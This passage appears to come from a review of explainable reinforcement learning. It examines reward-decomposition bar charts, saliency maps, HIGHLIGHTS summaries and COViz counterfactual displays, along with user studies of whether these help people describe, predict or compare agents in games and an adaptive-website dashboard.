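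MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by replacing any positive target for the crash forecast with 0 and penalizing the network for making positive crash forecasts. The agent learned to land just as well as before, and the forecasts became easier to interpret. However, checking the sign reveals only impossible values, so a crash forecast of −5 would go uncorrected even if the correct value were −50.

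Comparing the forecasts with the rewards the agent later collects can reveal further errors. When MacGlashan and colleagues did this for the lander, most components matched well, but the landing forecast was flat after touchdown when it should have been rising. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during that time, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the bonus would come. They added an input that measured the time since the rocket stopped moving, and trained new forecasts with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical error was 5.61 points without the new input and 1.05 with it.

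This check covers only the actions the agent takes. To test the bar for a rejected action, a developer would have to make the agent take that action and then let it continue as usual, repeating this many times if the outcome involves chance. This is easy in a simulator, but it could be expensive or dangerous with a real vehicle.

Checking only the total would miss component errors that cancel out. MacGlashan and colleagues met a related problem with Ant, a simulated walking robot. The robot's runs seldom ended in failure, so the network had few examples of failure and made large errors in its forecasts of the separate reward components when one occurred. They suspected that an agent forecasting only the total reward was less affected because the penalty for moving and the reward for progress partly cancelled out in its single forecast.

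### When an accurate bar is not the reason

On the slippery floor in B, the bars for moving right are 9 for treasure and −1 for the pit, and both are accurate. The agent moves right because of the treasure, and the pit doesn't change its choice. If we delete the pit forecasts for all four actions, "right" still has the highest total. If we delete the treasure forecasts instead, the agent goes left, where the pit forecast is closest to 0.

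The influence measure that MacGlashan and colleagues applied to the lander is based on the same idea. Ideally, it would compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without one type. That would require training a new agent for every reward type, so they instead delete the type from the current agent's forecasts. This shortcut shows only what affects the decision now.

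Deleting one type at a time can also miss types that matter. Suppose gold and treasure both lie to the right, and either alone would make the agent go there. The agent would still go right if only one of them were deleted, so neither would appear to matter. A developer would have to delete both to see their effect.

In some actor-critic agents, the bars are even less closely connected to the action. They show the critic's forecasts, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that some methods train the actor on the rewards it has received instead. Such an agent's bars could be accurate even if the forecasts they show had little influence on its actions.

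### What inaccurate explanations do to people's predictions

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how an explanation's accuracy affects people's understanding. Their experiment used time-series classification instead of a reward-trained agent. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the class.

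For one group, the researchers centred the heat map on the correct part of the curve. For the other three, they shifted it so that it overlapped that part by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right part | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
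|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%. They had little room to get worse after that, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. The researchers could not tell whether the difference between 100% and 85% was real. Baer and colleagues take the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%.

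Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. So the inaccurate heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well. Prediction and description again gave different results, as only 12 of the 23 good predictors described the rule correctly.

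People's ratings of their own understanding fell less sharply than their scores. In the group with correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were close to guesswork. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate ones were just useless or drew people's attention away from the right part of the curve.

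These percentages don't set a standard for reward bars. Moving a heat map sideways is a different kind of error from predicting gold that the agent will never collect, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a set of bars to be 70% correct. The simulated AI was also always right, so an accurate heat map was correct about both the AI and the task. In Cliffworld, HRA's bars accurately showed the calculation that kept the agent below the treasure, but the calculation was wrong. Baer and colleagues did not test whether people can recognize a faulty AI when the explanation accurately shows its faulty reasoning.

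## The 124-person experiment with a strategy game

In September and October 2018, Anderson and colleagues ran an experiment at Oregon State University with 124 students who had no training in AI. They tested whether reward bars helped the students describe an agent and predict its moves. This was the agent whose bars showed heavy losses from hitting its own side. The researchers published a short account in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* and a much fuller one the following year.

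### The game and the displays

People who watch a commercial strategy game often notice different things, because so much happens at once. *StarCraft II*, for example, allows about 10²⁶ possible actions. Anderson and colleagues built a simpler game, in which the agent has four actions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quarters. The objects in the quarters are forts, towns, cities or other tanks, coloured black for enemies and white for friends.

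The agent has to attack something at each decision. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or a friend suffers damage. After destroying its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. A large fort can bring more points than a small one but also does more damage, so the agent may live longer if it attacks the small one.

The agent forecasts six types of reward, which cover damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. It forecasts all six for each of four possible targets, so the full chart has 24 bars. None of the six types is named after enemy tanks or the agent's own tank.

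Some participants saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the agent's input that most affect its output. A program made the maps by changing one object at a time, such as by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and recording how much a forecast changed. Brighter colours showed larger changes in the forecast. Each forecast had a row of five maps, for health, size, tanks, whether an object was a fort or a city, and whether it was a friend or an enemy.

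There were four groups, whose sizes follow from the published test statistics.

| Group | What people saw after each prediction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent's move and the score | 31 |
| Saliency | The same, plus one row of saliency maps | 31 |
| Bars | The same as control, plus reward bars for all four targets | 32 |
| Combined | The same as control, plus reward bars and four rows of saliency maps | 30 |

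Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial. The researchers told participants that saliency maps were like where the AI's eyes come to rest, and that reward bars showed how many points the AI predicted it would score later. Participants then worked through 14 decisions, with 12 minutes for the first and 8 minutes for each of the others.

At each decision, participants first saw only the map and the score, made their prediction and wrote down their reason for it. The program then revealed the agent's move and the display for their group, so a display could help only with later predictions. People who saw a display also had to say which bar or map was most important and why, and the combined group did this for both displays.

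### Marking the descriptions

After the last decision, each participant described how the agent worked. Descriptions were scored out of 100, with 25 points for each of four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximizes its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. The last idea was split into 12.5 points for "large" and 12.5 for "healthy".

Participants earned extra points for finer observations. They gained 10 for noticing that the agent neglected enemy tanks, 10 for noticing that it expected penalties it had no reason to expect, and 5 each for saying that it looked ahead and that it became reckless when it was about to die. They lost 15 points for naming the wrong goal for the agent, such as protecting its own tank, and usually 5 for a smaller misunderstanding. Anderson and colleagues tried other values for the extras and deductions,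 and the comparison between groups hardly changed.

The marking rule for score maximization was generous, giving the 25 points to any answer in which the agent assigns scores and acts on them, which is more or less what a reward chart shows. Of the people who saw reward bars, 36 (58%) mentioned this idea, compared with 10 (16%) of everyone else. That difference is worth about 10 points in the average score. Much of the bars' effect on people's descriptions may have come from teaching them the basic fact that the agent acts on scores it assigns.

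### Why only the combined group stood out

The combined group described the agent significantly better than the control group (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). If the displays made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about five times in a thousand. The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 31 in individual scores. Neither the bars group nor the saliency group differed significantly from the control group.

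Anderson and colleagues found that the two groups that saw reward bars, taken together, did significantly better than the two that did not (F = 6.45, p = 0.012). This suggests that the bars may help even without saliency maps. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a smaller advantage that fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

These results fit together, as some invented group averages show.

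| | No bars | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| No saliency maps | 40 | 54 |
| Saliency maps | 50 | 63 |

In this example, the bars raise scores by 14 points without saliency maps and by 13 with them, so they work without the maps. With groups of about 30 and scores as widely spread as the real ones, a gap of 23 points is significant but a gap of 14 is not, so comparing bars alone with control would show "no significant difference". Pooling the groups compares 62 people who saw the bars with 62 who didn't, which is enough to detect the average gap of 13.5 points.

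So the experiment doesn't show whether people need both displays. The combined group had the largest advantage to detect because it benefited from both.

The pooled comparison also has weaknesses. Half of the participants who saw bars also had saliency maps, and they had more maps available than the saliency group. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which arose because they wanted the maps to match the outputs on the screen. The saliency group saw one row of maps, for the agent's chosen action, while the combined group could look at four. Any advantage of the combined group might come partly from the additional maps. Comparing bars alone with the control group avoids this problem, but that comparison was too small to settle the matter.

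Another complication is that the question about the most important bar made participants who saw the bars study the chart and put its meaning into words 14 times, while the control group had no equivalent exercise. People who only glance at a chart might learn less from it.

The groups also differed in their share of engineering students. The researchers assigned displays at random to sessions of one to six people, not to individuals. Engineering students made up 39% of the control and saliency groups, 59% of the bars group and 66% of the combined group. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the bar viewers' advantage, because engineering students in the two groups with bars scored slightly lower on their descriptions than other students.

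In the control group, people with at least ten hours of experience with strategy games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was 0.31 in the saliency group, −0.02 in the bars group and −0.19 in the combined group. Perhaps the bars gave inexperienced players information that experienced players had already guessed. With about 30 people in each group, though, only the correlation of 0.44 is clearly different from zero.

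### What bar viewers noticed

The best evidence that the bars gave people real insight is that eight people described how the agent predicted too much harm to friendly units, and all eight had seen the bars. These exaggerated predictions were left over from the agent's random moves in training. If the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight people had seen them would have been about three in a thousand.

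One participant wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" if a map contained four friendly forts. The participant who wrote the highest-scoring description, a member of the combined group, reasoned that an agent that expects to harm its friends later has a reason not to live too long. By the third decision, this participant wrote, the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, so it attacked the largest and healthiest enemy to take the most damage.

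People without bars were unlikely to discover this flaw, because it was in the agent's forecasts and barely showed in its moves. It is a good example of what a reward chart can add to watching the agent play. Still, only 8 of the 62 people who saw the bars mentioned it, after studying 14 charts, so a developer who relied on ordinary users to report such a fault would need many of them.

People who saw the bars also made up 9 of the 13 who said that the agent took its future score into account, not just its immediate one. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, as 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps. These numbers are small, though, and a split of 10 to 5 could easily be luck.

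### Predicting the next attack

The bars helped people much less in predicting the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, no group improved over time, and each of the four groups was the most accurate at several decisions.

At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any display, so these decisions were too easy to show differences between the groups. At decisions 10 and 12, which were too hard, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

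Participants who saw the reward bars had their clearest advantage when enemy tanks were involved. The agent ignored a tank that was threatening a friend unless the tank was the only enemy on the map. Most people expected the agent to rescue the friend. Someone in the saliency group wrote, "Before attacking you need to save your territory first". A participant who saw the bars reasoned that "destroying enemy base will give you more point than destroying a tank". The chart had bars for enemy forts but none named after tanks, which may be how the bar viewers worked this out.

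Tanks appeared at decisions 3, 4 and 7. At each, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them, but predictions at decisions 4 and 7 were still poor in every group. The published totals for decision 4 are inconsistent, so the size of the advantage there is uncertain.

At decisions 6, 9 and 11 the order was reversed. The control group did best and the combined group did worst, although the combined group later wrote the best descriptions. Anderson and colleagues attributed the reversal to too much information. At decision 6 the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and a control participant predicted this for that reason. A participant in the combined group tried to weigh the agent's own health, then whether the target was a friend or an enemy, then the target's health, and predicted wrongly.

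Those two answers also suggest another explanation. The combined participant wrote that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). This is correct as a general rule, and the marking scheme awarded 12.5 points for it. The control participant's reason, stated as a general rule, would have lost 5 points. At decision 6 the agent made an exception to its usual preference, so a person who had learned the preference was worse off than one who hadn't. It is hard to know how often this happened without the answers from decisions 9 and 11.

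All these patterns may be partly due to luck. If the four groups were equally good at predicting, the two groups with bars would still take the top two places one time in six, or at about two of the 14 decisions. The control group would come first and the combined group last one time in twelve, or at about one decision. The actual counts were three and three, setting aside decision 5, which nearly everyone got right. The tank result is a little more convincing than its count alone, because all three decisions share a feature that the bars could plausibly explain. But the researchers identified that feature after seeing the results.

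### Giving credit for near misses

The results may have been weak because each prediction counted only as right or wrong. Someone who picked the agent's second choice scored the same as someone who picked its last choice. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with partial credit.

The researchers scored participants' predictions with three measures. Loss in value is the agent's forecast for the action it took minus its forecast for the action the participant predicted. Loss in rank is how many places lower the predicted action falls when the actions are ordered by the agent's forecasts. Modified rank-biased overlap is a score for how closely the agent's ranking of the targets matches a ranking by how many people in a group chose each one. At decision 1, the agent's four forecasts were 31, −28,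 −284 and −313. A participant who predicted the second-best action therefore lost 59 points in value and one place in rank, and one who predicted the third-best lost 315 points and two places.

Neither kind of loss differed significantly between the groups over the 14 decisions (p = 0.87 for value and p = 0.59 for rank). The combined group had the best or joint-best overlap score at 10 decisions, the control and saliency groups at 8 each, and the bars group at 7. Koujalgi and colleagues also tried to explain the predictions statistically, using the objects on the map and the display people had seen as factors. They removed the least useful factors one by one, starting with the display.

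The agent's forecasts exaggerated the losses from hitting friends, so the value-based measure's penalty for a wrong prediction depended partly on a flaw in the agent. Ranks are less sensitive to this flaw, and using them led to the same result.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit of bars for prediction, because each group had about 30 people and, on many decisions, nearly everyone was right or nearly everyone was wrong. A large and general benefit would probably have shown up.

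Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment that bears on the idea of overload. They gave 86 students up to three displays and asked them to predict an agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses on a 36-square board. On the first of four predictions, people with one particular pair of displays did significantly worse than the rest. On average, the agent ranked their predicted move 15.4 places below its own choice, compared with 10.6 for people with no display. People with all three displays averaged 6.8, although they should have done worst if the amount of information were the whole problem.

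### Guessing the next chart

The written reasons show that many bar viewers made their predictions by trying to imagine the chart that would appear after the move. One wrote that a target would "provide the most damage rewards and most destruction rewards", which is in effect a guess about the height of two bars.

Anderson and colleagues counted how often each participant did this and how often the participant mentioned the current state of the game, such as an object's health.

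| Group | Guessed the next display (average out of 14) | Cited the current game (average out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 11.6 |
| Saliency | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| Bars | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Combined | 3.3 | 10.4 |

People with bars guessed the next display more than three times as often as people with only saliency maps, a significant difference (p = 0.00005 across the three groups). The bars group also referred to the game significantly less often than the others (p = 0.0007 across all four groups). Without the bars group, the remaining differences were no longer significant. In the combined group, which saw both displays, 91% of guesses were about the bars alone, and only two people predicted both.

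The agent attacks the target with the highest total, so a person who correctly guessed the chart's bars could predict the move. But people had seen charts only for earlier maps, and guessing a new one meant working out 24 forecasts from a map with different objects and different health. The strategy didn't clearly help. The two groups with bars ranked first on five decisions combined, three of which involved tanks, while the saliency group alone ranked first on five.

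At decision 10, all 32 people in the bars group wrongly predicted which target the agent would attack. If they had been guessing at random among the four targets, the chance of this would have been about one in ten thousand, so something they had in common must have misled them. One of them expected the agent to attack the large fort with the least health, but it attacked a different one.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent's health may have influenced this choice. The saliency maps could show that the agent was sensitive to health, but no bar was labeled as damage to its own tank. A participant in the combined group predicted the move correctly by reasoning that the agent would choose a target that offered enough benefit while preserving its health. But the combined group did no better than guessing overall, so the maps did not help much.

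The counts in the table come from what participants wrote, and the researchers had no eye-tracking data. They also had trouble telling when someone was using a saliency map. If a participant wrote that the agent would attack a small fort with low health, the markers counted this as a reference to the game, although the participant might have been thinking of the maps for size and health. The saliency group may therefore have guessed its next display more often than the table suggests. Such miscounting doesn't explain why the bars group cited the game less than the control group, which had no display.

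People can rely too heavily on an old display in other games too. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had 69 people predict an agent's moves in another version of noughts and crosses, and showed about half of them the agent's top five options for its latest move. The two groups' predictions differed noticeably at six of the 17 moves. At three of these, the game was continuing as before, and choosing from the old list usually worked well. At the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list chose an outdated option from it significantly more often than people who hadn't. A reward chart also describes a decision the agent has already made, and Anderson and colleagues' participants often faced an entirely new map.

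### Time and mental effort

After the experiment, participants rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. Those who had seen bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54).

This comparison left out the control group, so the result doesn't measure how much effort the bars add compared with watching the game with no display. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because about half of the people who saw them were in the combined group and also had four rows of saliency maps to read.

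The combined group was especially pressed for time. Anderson and colleagues estimated how long it would need by taking the control group's time and adding the extra time taken by each group that saw only one display. The combined group took longer than this at every decision. Its members also felt more rushed than a similar sum of the other groups' ratings would predict (p = 0.015). One of them found it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

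The extra saliency maps could account for some of this. The estimate assumed that people in the combined group would read one row of maps, as the saliency group did, but they had four rows available. Only eye-tracking could have shown how many they read.

The time limit may have affected the results. The combined group ran out of time 17 times, while *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports only 10 timeouts across the other three groups. The 17 timeouts were about 4% of the combined group's decisions, too few to explain its poor predictions directly, but people may have hurried to avoid reaching the limit. Without a limit, the same displays might have led to better predictions, though people would have taken even longer. Anderson and colleagues also note that 14 decisions may be too few for people to form a good mental model, and that their results may not apply to games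 with more possible actions.

They advise designers to let people call up an explanation when they want one. Most of the control group needed no help with the easy decisions, and a chart may only have got in the way. The experiment didn't test explanations on request, since everyone received the same display after every decision, whether or not they wanted it.

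## Later experiments with reward bars

In the strategy-game experiment, reward bars seemed to help people describe the agent but hardly helped them predict its moves. All the participants studied the same agent, so the experiment couldn't show whether bars help people distinguish agents with different priorities. Septon and colleagues tested this in 2022 with four agents in a driving game and three in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

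### Seven agents and four displays

In the driving game, the agent steers a green car along a four-lane highway among other cars. At each step it can move one lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. The four agents learned from different rewards.

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
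| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every agent lost 3 points if it crashed, and the crash ended the drive. The charts had a bar for each kind of reward in the table but none for crashing.

The *Ms. Pac-Man* agents played for the same points but with different weights on them. The normal-pill agent had a weight of 1 on everything. The power-pill agent had 1 for power pills and 0.01 for the rest. The ghost agent had 10 for eating blue ghosts, 0.1 for either kind of pill and 0.01 for dying. (Ghosts turn blue for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pill, and only then can Pac-Man eat them.)

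Septon and colleagues varied two things, which gave four groups of participants.

| | Situations picked at random | Situations picked by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | Video clips | Video clips |
| Bars | Still images with reward bars | Still images with reward bars |

Each participant saw eight situations for each driving agent, or five for each *Ms. Pac-Man* agent. Each clip ran from ten steps before the situation to ten steps after it. The driving charts had bars for all five actions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, many of the nine joystick moves have the same effect, so the charts had bars only for the action the agent chose.

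### How HIGHLIGHTS picks situations

HIGHLIGHTS is a method for making policy summaries that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. A program records the agent at play, gives every state an importance score and keeps the states with the highest scores. For the driving game, the score was the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For *Ms. Pac-Man*, Septon and colleagues compared the best action with the second-best instead of the worst, because the agents often ignored the duplicate moves and gave them low Q-values in every situation. This can change a summary considerably. On the grid's dry floor, the best-minus-worst rule picks out B, the cell beside the pit. With the second-best action instead, B barely stands out, because its gap is 1 and A's is 0.9. The second-best move in B is to bump into the wall, so the pit no longer affects the gap.

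The *Ms. Pac-Man* summaries also left out states that closely resembled ones already chosen. For the random groups, every recorded state was equally likely to be chosen, so common situations appeared most often. Septon and colleagues prepared ten random sets for the driving agents and five for the *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, in case one set was unusually good or bad.

Researchers still use the best-minus-worst rule. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) used it to pick 100 of the 306 states that came up in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. They compared four explanation methods on computed measures, such as the time taken to generate an explanation. These measures can't show whether a person would understand the explanation.

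### What the bars added

Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for each game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, which left 127 for the driving game and 159 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants read a plain-language account of how the agent forecasts its score and had to pass a quiz before starting. They then compared the agent's priorities two at a time. Each comparison had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

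Bars improved the answers in both games. In the driving game, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018). In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the same four comparisons all gave p < 0.001. Choosing the clips with HIGHLIGHTS helped the *Ms. Pac-Man* participants who had no bars (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference in the driving game. Septon and colleagues suspect that behaviour on the highway varies too little for the choice of clips to matter much.

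Among people who had reward bars, choosing the situations with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant difference in either game. Septon and colleagues had expected the combination of bars and HIGHLIGHTS to do best. They suggest it may still have helped with two agents, because each had two nearly equal priorities. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Display | Fast and Furious | Ghost agent |
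|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random situations with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS situations with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Fast and Furious was difficult because it earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The result for the combination was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.69), and the result for bars with random situations was 0.44 (0.34 to 0.54). Because the intervals overlap so much and only two of seven agents were singled out, this difference is weak evidence at most. The difference between people with and without bars is larger. Those who watched only clips did worse than chance, perhaps because a fast car in traffic has to change lanes often, which can look like a preference.

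The bars appeared less useful with the ghost agent. No group scored above the one-third expected from guessing, and among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS situations, bars raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.31. It is also puzzling that Septon and colleagues report only a small difference between the agent's Q-values for a blue ghost and an ordinary pill. If the weights simply multiply the points, a blue ghost was worth at least 200 to the agent and a pill 0.1.

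Satisfaction did not follow accuracy. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the average satisfaction rating was 4.93 out of 7 for random clips and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three displays. In the driving game, the ratings did not differ between displays.

### A question the bars nearly answer

The participants had to say, for example, whether an agent preferred normal pills or power pills, while looking at a chart with one bar for each. One participant explained that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues themselves suggest that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task, which would explain why a better choice of situations added so little.

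The way they trained the agents makes the fit closer still. Their bars came from HRA, which forecasts each type of reward as if the agent would pursue nothing else from the next move on. A reward of r on every move is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

which is 10r if γ is 0.9. Now put the Good Citizen in the right-most lane of an empty road, and suppose that fast driving earns its 1 point on every move. A car that cared only about changing lanes could change on every move, so HRA's forecast for lane changes is about 30. By the same reasoning it forecasts about 10 for speed and 80 for the right-most lane. These are the reward settings of 3, 1 and 8, multiplied by ten.

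An accurate chart would forecast 0 for lane changes, 10 for speed and 80 for the lane. The Good Citizen earns most by staying in the right-most lane, so it would stop changing lanes and earn nothing more for doing so. A person who read this chart correctly would rank speed above lane changes, and the experimenters would mark the answer wrong because their key put lane changes second. Traffic makes the real forecasts less tidy, but the example suggests that HRA's bars could have been better clues in this test because of the same fault that makes them poor predictions.

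Participants who watched videos had a difficult task, because a clip of a car sitting in the right-most lane doesn't show whether the agent would rather change lanes or speed up. Reward bars can provide information about the reward settings that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't necessarily help someone understand what the agent will do.

In *Ms. Pac-Man* the answer key has a different weakness, because it is based partly on the Q-values that the bars display. Participants who read the bars well would therefore tend to agree with the key even where the Q-values misrepresented the agent. However, the key was also based on what the experimenters saw when they watched the agents play.

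The groups also differed in whether they saw still images or videos. People with bars saw stills, everyone else watched videos, and no group saw stills without bars. Septon and colleagues chose stills because an earlier study had found that people struggled to take in the details of an explanation while a video was running. This difference probably doesn't explain the bars' advantage. A still image can't show a lane change or a chase, so if anything the people with bars had less information.

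The goal-identification test by Towers and colleagues indirectly checks how much the names of the bars matter. One of their displays showed how much reward a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, but not what the reward was for. With this display, the 100 participants identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that margin came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. With the best display, a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, they were right 53.0% of the time.

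In that experiment, video beat a forecast of reward, the opposite of what Septon and colleagues found. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to one cause, but labels are probably part of the reason, because without them a participant has to work out which goal would produce a given stream of points.

### Adding the road not taken

Reward bars give a number for an action the agent rejected, but they don't show what would have happened if the agent had taken it. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) introduced a display that does, called COViz ("counterfactual outcome visualization"), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*.

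1. The program runs the agent in a simulator and, at every state, notes its best and second-best actions.
2. It makes the agent take the second-best action once, then lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps.
3. It returns the simulator to the original state and lets the agent take its best action.
4. It plays the two paths together, with the real car in green and a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

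Amitai and colleagues ran each agent 200 times and used paths of seven steps. To pick the most telling situations, they compared the states in which the two paths ended:

I(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_alternative)|

Here V is the agent's forecast of its total future reward from a state, and the two states are the final states of the two paths. Participants saw the four situations with the highest scores, and no two of these could share more than five states.

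Amitai and colleagues had first tried to choose situations by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but this produced pairs of paths that were almost identical, because after one unwanted action the car went back to what it had been doing. They regard this as a weakness of COViz itself, since a single different action often makes no lasting difference, and they suggest forcing a series of actions instead.

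The six-cell grid shows a further limit. In B, the second-best action is to bump into the wall above, after which the agent goes right and collects the treasure one move late. COViz would show two routes to the treasure but never the pit, because moving down is the worst action, not the second-best. The program can be set to use the worst action or one the user selects, but Amitai and colleagues didn't test these settings.

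### Bars and paths together

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on highway agents with the same reward settings as the Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. The bars again came from HRA, and participants again had to say which of two reward types the agent preferred. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) note in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a shorter account of the work, that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing gives a score of about 0.33.

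In study 1, 115 people each saw all three agents with one kind of display. In study 2, 49 people each saw all three agents, each with a different display. The scores are the average share of correct answers.

| Display | People in study 1 | Score in study 1 | Score in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 27 | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
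| COViz and reward bars | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, people who saw bars and COViz together scored higher than people who saw either display alone (p < 0.001 each time). Based on the test statistic for study 1, a randomly chosen person with both displays would outscore a randomly chosen person with only bars about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Scores with bars alone and COViz alone did not differ significantly in either study.

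Combining displays helped more clearly here than in the strategy game or the HIGHLIGHTS experiment. Amitai and colleagues' explanation is that people can use the bars to answer "why?" and the paths to answer "what if?". One participant wrote that the graphs showed how the agent was rewarded and the videos showed what happened as a result.

A simpler explanation for some of the gain may be that the combined display had more bars. According to the description of the displays, the bars-only chart covered just the action the agent chose, while the chart in the combined display also covered the alternative. A chart of one action leaves out what the agent gave up, as in the example of the swerving car. Adding a group that saw bars for both actions but no video would settle this.

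In study 2, participants always saw the combined display last, after they had judged two agents. Practice could have raised the display's score, but study 1 didn't always show it last and produced almost the same result, so practice is unlikely to be the main cause. Study 2's p-values are less reliable than they look, because the statistical test treated each person's three scores as if they came from different people.

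The comparison with plain summary clips also needs some caution. Septon, Amitai and Amir describe study 1 as having 90 people and three displays, none of which is the clips alone. They may therefore have added the clips-only group later. If so, its members could differ from the other participants in ways that random assignment would have balanced.

Combining the two displays helped most with one agent, which Amitai and colleagues call "tricky". They explain that it prioritized changing lanes first and the right-most lane second, and that the two tend to go together. Their reward table gives these priorities to a different agent, so it isn't clear which agent people found easier to understand with both displays.

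The researchers repeated the main study with randomly chosen situations. When the situations were informative, all the explanations were useful and no display was significantly better than another. When they were uninformative, people did worse than chance with bars alone or COViz alone, and better than chance only with the two combined. People learn little from a chart of a moment when not much is at stake, so a tool that adds bars to an agent also needs a sensible way of choosing when to show them.

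In study 2, the combination helped people most, but 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing for me". Twenty-eight ranked COViz first. In study 1, the people who saw only summary clips were the most satisfied, averaging 5.4 out of 7, though their answers were no better than guesses. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, but they don't support choosing a display by its ratings.

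### A dashboard for software engineers

All of these participants were members of the public judging agents in games. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) came closer to professional use. Its agent manages a simulated website as the number of visitors changes. The agent can add or remove servers, or adjust a "dimmer" that sets how many requests receive optional extras such as recommendations. Its reward combines user satisfaction (weight 4), revenue (weight 2) and running costs (weight 1).

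The agent learned with drQ's update rule, so all its components made forecasts for the same policy. The XRL-DINE dashboard showed these forecasts as stacked bars, along with the history of the website, the rewards received and the actions taken. It also marked moments when one type of reward favoured a different action from the one the agent took.

The dashboard has two versions of the bars. One shows the forecasts themselves. The other subtracts from each forecast the lowest one for the same reward type across all actions, so no bar is negative. On the grid's slippery floor, the forecasts for moving right from B are 9 for treasure and −1 for the pit. The lowest forecasts in B are 0 for treasure and −10 for the pit, so both adjusted bars are 9.

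The adjustment makes small differences easier to see, and it doesn't change which action has the highest total because it subtracts the same amount from every action. But the pit now appears to contribute as much as the treasure. A trained reader will understand that going right avoids 9 points of the loss that going down would bring, while someone else might conclude that the agent likes the pit.

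Metzger and colleagues give an example of how a developer might use the chart. When visitor numbers rose, the agent turned down the optional extras instead of adding servers. At one later step, the bars showed that doing nothing scored slightly higher than adding a server. User satisfaction alone would not have put it ahead, so the small contribution from running costs made the difference. A developer who wanted more servers in such cases would know to look first at the weight on running costs.

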